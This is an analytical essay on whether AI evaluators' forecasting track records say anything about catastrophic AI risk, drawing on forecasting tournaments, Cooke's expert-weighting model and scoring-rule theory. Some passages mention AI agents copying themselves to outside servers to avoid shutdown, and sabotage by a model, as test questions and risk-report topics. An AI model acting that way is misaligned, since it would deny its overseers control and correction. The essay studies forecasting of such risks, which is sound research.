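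Luck in the accuracy scores makes it less certain how underlying skill relates to risk estimates. The true correlation could be as high as 0.21 if luck accounted for half of the variance in measured accuracy, or 0.34 if it accounted for four-fifths. Missing answers would widen the range further, and many people left the tournament early. A reader of the institute's announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

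Even a precisely measured correlation of zero between accuracy on settled questions and the size of long-range estimates would not show that skill fails to carry over. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 3% and every skilled forecaster estimates 3%, while half of the unskilled ones say 1% and the other half say 9%. Skill carries over perfectly, but the unskilled forecasters' errors cancel on a logarithmic scale, so accuracy has no correlation with the size of the estimate. Conversely, if all the forecasters who were accurate on settled questions said 1% and everyone else said 6%, the correlation would be strong, but the 1% estimate could still be wrong about 2100. Measuring whether accuracy carries over requires outcomes for both the settled and the distant questions, and the distant outcomes are not yet known.

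The finding implies that giving more weight to participants who did well on the 38 questions would probably change the overall estimates of long-run risk very little. Short-run accuracy doesn't add much support to either the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction or the experts' 6%.

One reason may be that people who disagreed about the distant future mostly agreed about the near future. The tournament report, as quoted by the same reader, found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If both camps give a benchmark result the same probability, that result is not evidence for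 one camp over the other.

Karger and colleagues suspect that people reason differently when nobody will grade them. Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, despite incentives to share good arguments. Instead of weighing the evidence impartially, participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of "embarrassing accuracy feedback" receded. If so, an evaluator could be careful when forecasting next quarter's test results but careless when forecasting catastrophe, because only the forecasts of test results will be scored. A more charitable explanation is that two people can agree about AI progress until 2025 and still honestly disagree about whether humans could control a much more capable system in 2060.

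The tournament also scored participants on intersubjective accuracy, the ability to predict other participants' forecasts, which can be measured without waiting for outcomes. Participants who were good at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This doesn't necessarily favour the lower estimates, because Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. They would lose points for this even if their own forecasts about AI were right. A similar problem arises when developers test forecasting software against a crowd's average forecast. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post about such software, notes that a system trained to match the crowd can never do better than the crowd. The tournament's crowd had underestimated AI progress, so agreement with it was a doubtful sign of insight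 on that subject.

Another reader of the announcement, however, noted that some forecasters with strong results in a public competition, including the group Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, gave higher estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The reader conceded that this was a very small sample and that people in these communities influence each other. Still, someone who selects forecasters by their record could get a higher or lower risk estimate depending on which record they use.

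### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts have long had to decide how much weight to give experts whose answers they cannot check. The established method closest to scoring AI evaluators is the classical model, developed by Roger Cooke and his colleagues. Clients for this work have included the European Commission, the British government and the US Environmental Protection Agency. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how the model works.

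1. The analysts choose the target questions, which existing data and models cannot answer adequately, and a set of seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analysts know them already or will learn them later.
2. Each expert answers both sets with probability distributions, for example by giving a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability.
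3. The analysts score each expert's answers to the seed questions for statistical accuracy and for informativeness.
4. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.
5. They use the weights to average the experts' distributions for the target questions.

Statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this one by chance. If an expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated, one true value in ten should fall outside them. With ten questions, the chance that three or more true values fall outside is 7%, and the chance of five or more is 0.16%. Informativeness measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a broad background distribution, so narrower ranges score higher.

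A simplified example with ten seed questions shows how the scores combine. It uses invented informativeness scores and doesn't account for experts whose ranges are too wide.

| Expert | True values outside the 90% ranges | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 | 82% |
| B | 3 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 | 18% |
| C | 5 | 0.0016 | 3 | 0.005 | None (below the cut-off) |

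Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but is wrong so often that this doesn't help their score. Statistical accuracy varies much more between experts than informativeness does, so an overconfident expert cannot make up for errors by giving narrow ranges. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions, the ratio of the best expert's statistical accuracy to the worst expert's had a geometric mean of 890,000. A separate paper on the same studies, Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

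This is a strong argument for testing experts before relying on them, but it is less clear that the test gives them the right incentives. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights reward experts for reporting their beliefs honestly on each question. Colson and Cooke show that the weights are proper asymptotically, meaning that experts maximize their expected weight in the long run by reporting honestly. With only about ten seed questions, an expert who wants more influence might still gain by misreporting a belief.

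### Testing the weights on other questions

Weighting by performance beat equal weighting on the seed questions in 32 of the 33 studies. But the analysts had used the same questions to set the weights, so the comparison favoured weights that partly reflected luck. Clemen also asked how the method performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

To find out, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the remaining ones, and used them to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. Tossing a coin for each study would produce at least nine wins 21% of the time, so this result was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng applied the same procedure to more studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weighting with 28 studies but no significant advantage with 40, although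 Colson and Cooke note that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from previously published ones.

Cooke argues that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Expert B, for example, missed three of ten seed questions. If the analysts remove a question that B missed, B has two misses out of nine and a statistical accuracy of 0.23, compared with three misses out of nine and 0.05 if they remove one that B got right. B therefore gets more weight on the questions that B got wrong. In his reply to Clemen, Cooke (2008) wrote that removing one of ten seed questions often changes such scores by a factor of two or three.

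Later researchers put more questions in the test set. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes several attempts to split the seed questions into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set. *The effect of the number of seed variables* (Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014) makes an exhaustive comparison of this type. In 74% of 75 million predictions, the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one. This is weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be, because the same seed questions appear in many different splits.

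Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions for training and the rest for testing. On the product of statistical accuracy and informativeness, performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of at least 26 wins would be about 0.1%.

Averaged over the studies, however, the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but only about 75% as statistically accurate. The classical model multiplies the two measures, so it rates the performance-weighted distributions higher (2 × 0.75 = 1.5). A regulator who needs a reliable upper bound on a model's abilities might still prefer the equally weighted distributions, because they had wider ranges and were better calibrated, which could matter more than precision for a safety margin.

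All these tests use seed questions, whose answers are known. Analysts rarely learn the true answers to the target questions, which is why they consulted experts. The validation studies therefore show only whether performance on some seed questions carries over to others from the same field, answered by the same experts in the same study. Even for questions this similar, researchers argued for years about whether the weights helped.

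An organiser could adapt the method for AI evaluators by using questions about the next model's test scores as seed questions. The target question might be how much time the model would save a novice doing laboratory work, and a later trial could check the answer. To apply the same weights to forecasts of the probability of human extinction, the organiser would have to assume that the people who best understand test scores also best understand extinction. None of the validation studies addresses that assumption.

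### A warning from AI forecasters

Researchers who use AI models as forecasters have a similar problem with benchmarks. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) caution in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a system that scores well on a set of forecasting questions may not forecast well in practice. They concede that they have not shown existing claims to be exaggerated, only that developers could have obtained good scores without forecasting well.

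A good score may not carry over to other subjects if many of the questions are of one kind. In a question set from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Many of these asked whether conflict would increase in a particular region. A system could do well on them by learning how conflict statistics usually change, but that would be of little use for predicting a scientific breakthrough. An AI evaluator's record would have the same problem if the regulator wanted advice on biological weapons and half of the questions concerned programming benchmarks, which are cheap to run.

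A good score can also depend on one lucky assumption. Paleka and colleagues consider a system that, in September 2024, forecasts political and economic events in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election. A system that assumes one candidate will win has a much better chance of an outstanding score than one that allows for both possibilities, but that assumption won't help it forecast other periods. The researchers recommend testing systems on several separate periods, with different major events still unknown in each.

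Their third concern is that a system may find human forecasts online and copy them. Its score then reflects those people's skill, and it would have nobody to copy on a question that no human has answered. An evaluator who repeats the trend line or the consensus would have the same problem, which would become obvious only when the trend broke. Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast. For human evaluators, this would require showing everyone the crowd's forecast and giving credit only for departures that improve accuracy.

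### New questions, new subjects, longer horizons

Forecasting skill carries over best to new questions of the same type. In a tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project started with more than 3,000 volunteers and selected a small group of superforecasters based on their results. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), the superforecasters' combined forecasts scored 0.146 and those of regular forecasters scored 0.195 (lower is better), a difference of about 25%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), citing work by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, says the tournament showed that systematic tracking can identify people who substantially outperform baselines. Using track records can also improve later forecasts considerably, so past scores must reflect more than luck.

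Good forecasters seem to lose some, but not all, of their accuracy when they move to a new subject. Superforecasters had mostly proved themselves on short-range questions about politics and economics. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they matched the experts overall and did far better than the public, although the public sample may also have made less effort. But on AI, they gave the four results in the table an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. General forecasting skill apparently could not fully substitute for knowledge of a fast-changing field. An evaluator's experience of testing models should help with AI questions, but it would not necessarily help with forecasting the political or military side of a catastrophe.

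Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis of decades of professional economic forecasts. The forecasters were fairly accurate about the near term but overconfident when looking a year or two ahead, because people easily underestimate how much underlying conditions can change.

A forecaster with a good short-term record may still give ranges that are too narrow for distant dates. If a quantity drifts at random, its typical change grows with the square root of time, so a range for 24 months ahead should be about 2.8 times as wide as one for three months ahead. If a forecaster's three-month ranges contain the result 90% of the time, ranges of the same width for 24 months ahead will contain it only 44% of the time. A regulator who wants to rely on evaluators' two-year forecasts should therefore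 check how accurate those have been, even if the evaluators' quarterly forecasts look good.

Sometimes a long-range forecast is clearly wrong well before its end date. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* gives the example of a forecast, made on 1 September, of 15,000 flu cases by the end of the year. If there are 10,000 cases in September alone, the forecast is almost certainly too low. An organiser could check forecasts of total losses from AI-assisted fraud in the same way. The method works only when the outcome builds up gradually, so it doesn't help with forecasts of sudden failures, which are the focus of much of the worry about powerful AI.

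The type of question may matter even more than the date. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* cautions that the clear-cut questions in tournaments don't reflect how messy real situations are. The probability of a catastrophe is also usually small, and skill at estimating small probabilities barely affects an average Brier score. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time.

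| Forecaster | Score on the even-chance questions | Score on the rare events | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees every rare event, gives base rates otherwise | 0.25 | 0 | About 0.125 |
| Has some skill on even-chance questions, gives base rates for rare events | 0.15 | 0.0475 | About 0.10 |

The second forecaster has the better average but knows nothing about which rare events will happen. Someone who chose an adviser on disasters by this average would choose the wrong person. Scoring the rare events separately avoids this mistake, but collecting enough of these events takes many questions.

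Answers about very small risks can also depend on the question's wording. In a public survey connected with the tournament, estimates of the chance of extinction were six orders of magnitude lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, because the experts had mostly thought about these risks before and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a thousandfold effect would far exceed the difference between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Good scores on questions with probabilities between 5% and 95% do not show that a forecaster is immune to this effect.

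Some of the researchers behind the tournament had anticipated these difficulties. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones between six months and two years away, and calls extending track records to long-horizon questions an open problem.

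The next substantial evidence should arrive in 2030, when another set of the tournament's questions resolves. The institute will then be able to check whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Their logarithmic penalties will be 4.6 and 2.4 if he has, and 0.01 and 0.09 if he hasn't, so the two groups' scores will differ substantially only if he has. The institute also plans to compare forecasts for 2050.

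No similar study of AI evaluators seems to exist. To conduct one, an organiser would have to ask the same evaluators to forecast both test results and some measurable harm several years later, such as the number of hospitals that AI-assisted hackers force to close. The organiser would also have to keep both sets of forecasts until the later outcome is known.

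## What can a forecasting record show about the probability of catastrophe?

An estimate of catastrophic risk usually combines the probability that a model will have some dangerous capability with the probability that a catastrophe will follow if it does. A forecasting record covers only the capability forecasts, because tests can settle those within months. People often disagree most about whether the capability would lead to harm.

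### The capability step and the harm step

If the catastrophe can happen only through the capability, then

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe if the capability appears)

Suppose two evaluators both give a capability a 30% chance of appearing. One thinks it would have a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe if it appears, and the other thinks 20%, so their overall risk estimates are 0.3% and 6%. Both get a Brier score of 0.49 if the capability appears and 0.09 if it doesn't. Their scores will stay identical over any number of questions as long as they give the same capability forecasts, even though one's estimate of the risk is 20 times the other's.

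Real disagreements can look much like this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks examining why they disagreed. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. But the groups gave similar medians, 88% and 90% respectively, for the chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. If all the risk comes from AI of this kind, their probabilities for the harm step are roughly 23% and 0.13%. Some of that gap still reflects disagreement about capabilities, specifically about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities.

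Engineers have long estimated the risk of a rare accident by breaking it down into smaller failures, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace this method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The method works best when people can list the ways a system might fail and have data on how often its parts fail. Jackson and colleagues consider it a poor fit for AI without major changes, because general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings and nobody can list their failures in advance.

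Splitting the harm step further can still help, since a trial or an incident count might settle some of the parts. But errors in the remaining parts multiply. If an evaluator overestimates each of five probabilities by a factor of two, the product is 32 times too high.

For now, experts supply most of the estimates in the harm step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their reasons and revise. Everyone first does some simple calibration exercises. For each level of AI capability, the experts then state a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Experienced forecasters question their reasoning. This process probably makes the experts estimate more carefully, but there is still no outcome to compare their estimates with.

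The harm step also depends on how people respond to the capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. An evaluator therefore has to predict laws and company policies as well as model capabilities, and experience testing models may not help much with that.

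### How little rare events teach

One could try to score forecasts of catastrophe directly, or forecasts of milder disasters that are also rare. Suppose one evaluator gives each of a series of such events a probability of 0.1%, and another gives 1%. Whenever an event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the lower estimate by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Whenever one happens, the evidence favours the higher estimate by a factor of 10. If the true probability is 0.1%, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the lower estimate rises on average by

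0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) = 0.0067

per question. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0, so it takes about 445 independent questions on average to reach them. If the true probability is 1%, the logarithm moves the other way by 0.0141 per question, and 213 questions are enough.

A run of 331 questions without an event would favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, but a single event would cancel the evidence from about 254 of them. Smaller probabilities are even harder to tell apart. If the true probability is 0.01%, distinguishing it from 0.1% takes about 4,500 questions.

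With three independent questions per model release and six releases a year, accumulating 445 questions would take about 25 years. The catastrophe itself provides at most one answer a year, and only its occurrence would settle the matter quickly. Bank supervisors can learn from exceeded bounds because banks produce a result every trading day and survive most of the bad ones.

### Why scores barely register the worst outcomes

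Smaller incidents are more common than catastrophes, so organisers might ask for a probability distribution over the amount of harm, such as the number of deaths from AI-assisted attacks next year. Every year would then produce a result to score. But two forecasts can score almost the same and still assign very different probabilities to the worst cases.

Suppose one evaluator's forecast of annual deaths puts all its probability below 1,000. Another evaluator multiplies those probabilities by 0.999 and puts the remaining 0.1% on an attack that kills 50 million people. In a year without such an attack, the second forecast's logarithmic score is only 0.001 worse, so it would take about 3,000 such years to favour the first forecast by 20 to 1. Yet the first forecast implies an average of fewer than 1,000 deaths a year, and the second at least 50,000.

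Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that this problem affects every proper scoring rule, apart from some technical exceptions. If a forecaster takes a correct forecast and mixes in a share λ of another forecast that allows much worse outcomes, the expected score gets worse by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number. A small enough λ makes this loss as small as one likes, but the worst outcome that the mixture allows stays just as bad however small λ is.

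No scoring rule can always give the honest answer the best expected score when evaluators are asked only for the worst possible outcome. Suppose an ordinary attack can kill at most 1,000 people and a rarer type can kill a million. The honest answer is a million if there is any chance at all of the rarer type. When that chance is zero, the honest answer is 1,000, so 1,000 must have the better expected score. But expected scores change gradually as the chance rises, so 1,000 still has the better expected score when the chance is very small, even though the honest answer is then a million.

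Brehmer and Strokorb's result concerns the far end of a distribution, such as the worst possible outcome or how quickly probabilities shrink as outcomes get worse. They note that less extreme quantities, such as a high quantile, are easier to score. A forecast of a precisely defined event, such as an attack that kills more than a million people, answers a yes/no question, so the Brier score rewards an honest probability. The difficulty there is a shortage of outcomes, as in the previous calculation. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper about machine-learning forecasts, mentions both limits and notes that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

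People often judge forecasters only after a disaster, which favours those who always predict one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because it can make a skilled forecaster look incompetent. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, a charge that someone who predicted an earthquake every week would have avoided. The scientists won their appeal.

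Asking forecasters for full probability distributions doesn't remove the dilemma. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, deliberately exaggerated distributions scored better than the best possible ones when only the largest 5% of outcomes counted. This effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but AI catastrophes aren't highly predictable.

Proper scores that give extra weight to extreme values restore the honest forecaster's lead over one who exaggerates. On a threshold-weighted CRPS that counted only the extreme range, where lower is better, the best possible forecast scored 0.018 and the exaggerated one 0.575. But the score barely separated the best forecast from that of a third forecaster, who knew only the long-run distribution and nothing about individual cases, and who scored 0.019.

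A regulator can avoid the dilemma by grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For example, it can validly check how often disasters followed when an evaluator gave them at least a 10% chance.

### If one skill drives both kinds of accuracy

The best argument for trusting a forecasting record beyond the questions it covers is that forecasting test results and forecasting catastrophe may draw on the same skill. An evaluator who looks for base rates, considers several explanations and admits uncertainty when predicting test results may well do the same for catastrophe. If so, a good record is a reason to trust the evaluator's estimate of catastrophe, even though nobody can score that estimate.

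How strong the evidence is depends on two numbers. One is the correlation, across evaluators, between skill on settled questions and accuracy on the target question. The other is the reliability of the record, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill instead of luck. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and the reliability is 0.6. The correlation between the record and accuracy on the target question is then

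0.3 × √0.6 = 0.23

Squaring this gives 0.054, so the record accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy on catastrophe.

A better forecasting record gives a small but real advantage in judging catastrophe. If accuracy about capabilities and accuracy about catastrophe both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3, the evaluator with the better record of two has a 57% chance of also being more accurate about catastrophe. Picking the best record out of ten gives a 64% chance of getting someone better than average. Collecting more forecasts would add little, because even a perfectly reliable record would raise the 57% only to 60%. A correlation of 0.6 would raise it to 65% at the original reliability, so it matters more to find out how closely the two skills are related.

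Nobody has measured that correlation for AI evaluators, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could not measure it because its long-range questions have not yet been resolved. A reliability of 0.6 seems high given how few independent results evaluators have so far.

Active Site, a nonprofit, ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted three core laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Only 6.6% of those who had just the internet completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who could also use AI models from mid-2025, and the difference was not statistically significant. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with AI. Superforecasters came closest and virologists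 were furthest off, although the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% among all forecasters and 0.18% among the most accurate fifth. That difference is small compared with the spread of estimates, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%. The most accurate group had only 15 members, ten of them superforecasters, so its lower median may reflect the views of superforecasters generally. Choosing advisers by their accuracy on this trial would have lowered the risk estimate somewhat, but we could not tell whether the new estimate was better.

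### Does a poor record count for more than a good one?

The correlation alone doesn't justify counting a poor record more heavily against an evaluator than a good record counts in their favour. With a correlation of 0.23, an evaluator whose record is one standard deviation above or below average should be 0.23 standard deviations from average, in the same direction, at judging the probability of catastrophe.

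The claim is more likely to hold if understanding capabilities is necessary but not sufficient for judging catastrophe. Suppose half of all evaluators understand capabilities well. Of these, 30% also judge the harm step well, and nobody else does, so 15% of all evaluators are good judges of catastrophe. The table shows how the probability that an evaluator is a good judge of catastrophe changes after a good or poor record, depending on how hard it is to earn a good one.

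| Standard for a good record | Chance of meeting it with understanding | Chance without | Good judge of catastrophe, after a good record | After a poor record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 30% | 22% | 7% |
| Strict | 40% | 5% | 27% | 12% |

Under the lenient standard, a poor record changes the probability slightly more than a good one, while under the strict standard a good record changes it much more. The two updated probabilities, weighted by how often each kind of record occurs, must average to the original 15%, so the rarer kind always moves the estimate further. A regulator can therefore tell which kind matters more from the share of evaluators who earn good records.

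If an evaluator must understand capabilities to judge catastrophic risk well, then a conclusively bad forecasting record would reduce to zero the probability that they judge it well. Even an endless perfect record could not raise that probability above 30%, because many people who understand capabilities misjudge how they lead to harm. But understanding capabilities may not be strictly necessary. A specialist in epidemics or industrial accidents might predict benchmark scores badly and still know a great deal about how a dangerous capability turns into deaths.

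Poor capability forecasts also distort the risk estimate. If an evaluator gives 5% to capabilities that appear 30% of the time, its estimate of the overall risk will be six times too low, even if it correctly estimates how likely those capabilities are to cause harm. A regulator can replace the 5% with a better forecaster's 30% and keep the harm estimate, but only if the evaluator has published the two estimates separately.

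### Forecasts of how an estimate would change

Evaluators can also make conditional forecasts, stating in advance which results would change their risk estimate and by how much. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI agent will copy itself to outside servers and avoid shutdown in a test by 2030. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 6% if this happens and 1% if it doesn't. Its overall estimate should then be 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. If it has published a different figure, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

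In 2030, a judge can score the 20% forecast. Anyone can also check whether the evaluator moves its risk estimate to 6% or 1% as it promised, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. But the judge cannot score the 6% or the 1%, because they are part of the harm step. An evaluator could forecast the test result perfectly, update its estimate exactly as announced, and still be wrong about the risk by a factor of 50.

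Some forecasting questions are much more useful than others for judging the probability of catastrophe. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 AI experts and superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Conditional Trees* measured each question's usefulness by its value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change the estimate. A question about an event that would change the estimate greatly still has a low value if the event almost certainly won't happen.

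The most informative question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and people responding ineffectively, had 6.3% of the maximum value. A question about AI systems depriving many people of basic rights by 2030, for instance by freezing their assets or keeping them from voting, had 3.6%. The most informative popular question taken from forecasting platforms had 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The exact figures are weakly supported because they come from eight people's quick answers about tiny probabilities, but a ninefold difference suggests that organisers should choose questions for how informative they are likely to be.

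Even well-chosen questions may do little to narrow disagreement about the probability of catastrophe. In the project with worried participants and sceptics, the participants estimated that one of the best questions for 2030 would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical worried participant and sceptic. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would take such a finding seriously because they wanted real demonstrations, and years without one would reassure the worried group. Twenty such questions would not necessarily close the gap, because the same development could determine the answers to several of them and the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't know how strongly the answers are correlated.

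People may also not change their estimates in the way conditional forecasts suggest. The biology experts had said they would raise their estimate of the yearly epidemic risk from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test, as OpenAI's o3 soon did. Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group, whose median estimate for a similar disaster was still 0.3%. The groups and definitions differed, so this is not a clean test. But a regulator that had raised its estimate to 1.5% when o3 passed would have had a figure five times the later group's median.

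Parry and colleagues' survey is closer to what a regulator would need. It asked forecasters how different results from a repeat of the laboratory trial would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. After learning that AI users in the 2025 trial had done far worse than most predictions, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These answers show how much weight forecasters give to laboratory skill, but whether that weight is right is still a matter of judgement.

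### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some disagreements between evaluators and developers are about the evidence rather than the probability. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence presented for it inadequate.

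Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its agent software and tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. People who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer, although their Brier scores would be 0.0001 and 0.20 if the model failed to reach that level. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage. Either change, with a clear definition of "replace", would make the capability step scorable.

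METR rated the parts of Anthropic's argument separately. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields, but was uncertain whether this was enough to consider the risk low, because AI might speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. For example, AI could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans chose the direction. Better forecasts of whether AI will replace entry-level researchers would not resolve this uncertainty, because it concerns the harm step.

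METR based its own conclusion partly on its tests of the model and partly on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. A lack of reports can be good evidence about whether a model has a capability. Suppose METR had initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model could automate such a field, and that if it could, there was a 90% chance that users would have discovered and reported it by then. The lack of reports would lower the 20% to about 2.4%. It would be much weaker evidence about how often a catastrophe would follow if a model did have the capability. METR (2026) also relied on public use when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It called that risk "very low but not negligible" and said it would have been less confident without weeks of public use without major incidents.

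No scoring rule could settle the dispute over Anthropic's evidence. If Opus 4.6 never causes a catastrophe, Anthropic's conclusion will have been correct, but METR could still be right that the argument for it was poor. To judge METR's criticism, a reader has to examine the survey and the reasoning. It also helps to know that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it did not and requested no redactions. Neither organisation attached a number to "very low", so they could agree on the phrase while one means 0.01% and the other 1%.

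By August the capability step had become harder to judge too. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, and its best task-based tests had saturated. Evaluators therefore need harder questions to keep scoring even the capability step. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested an outside review of the new report but had not.
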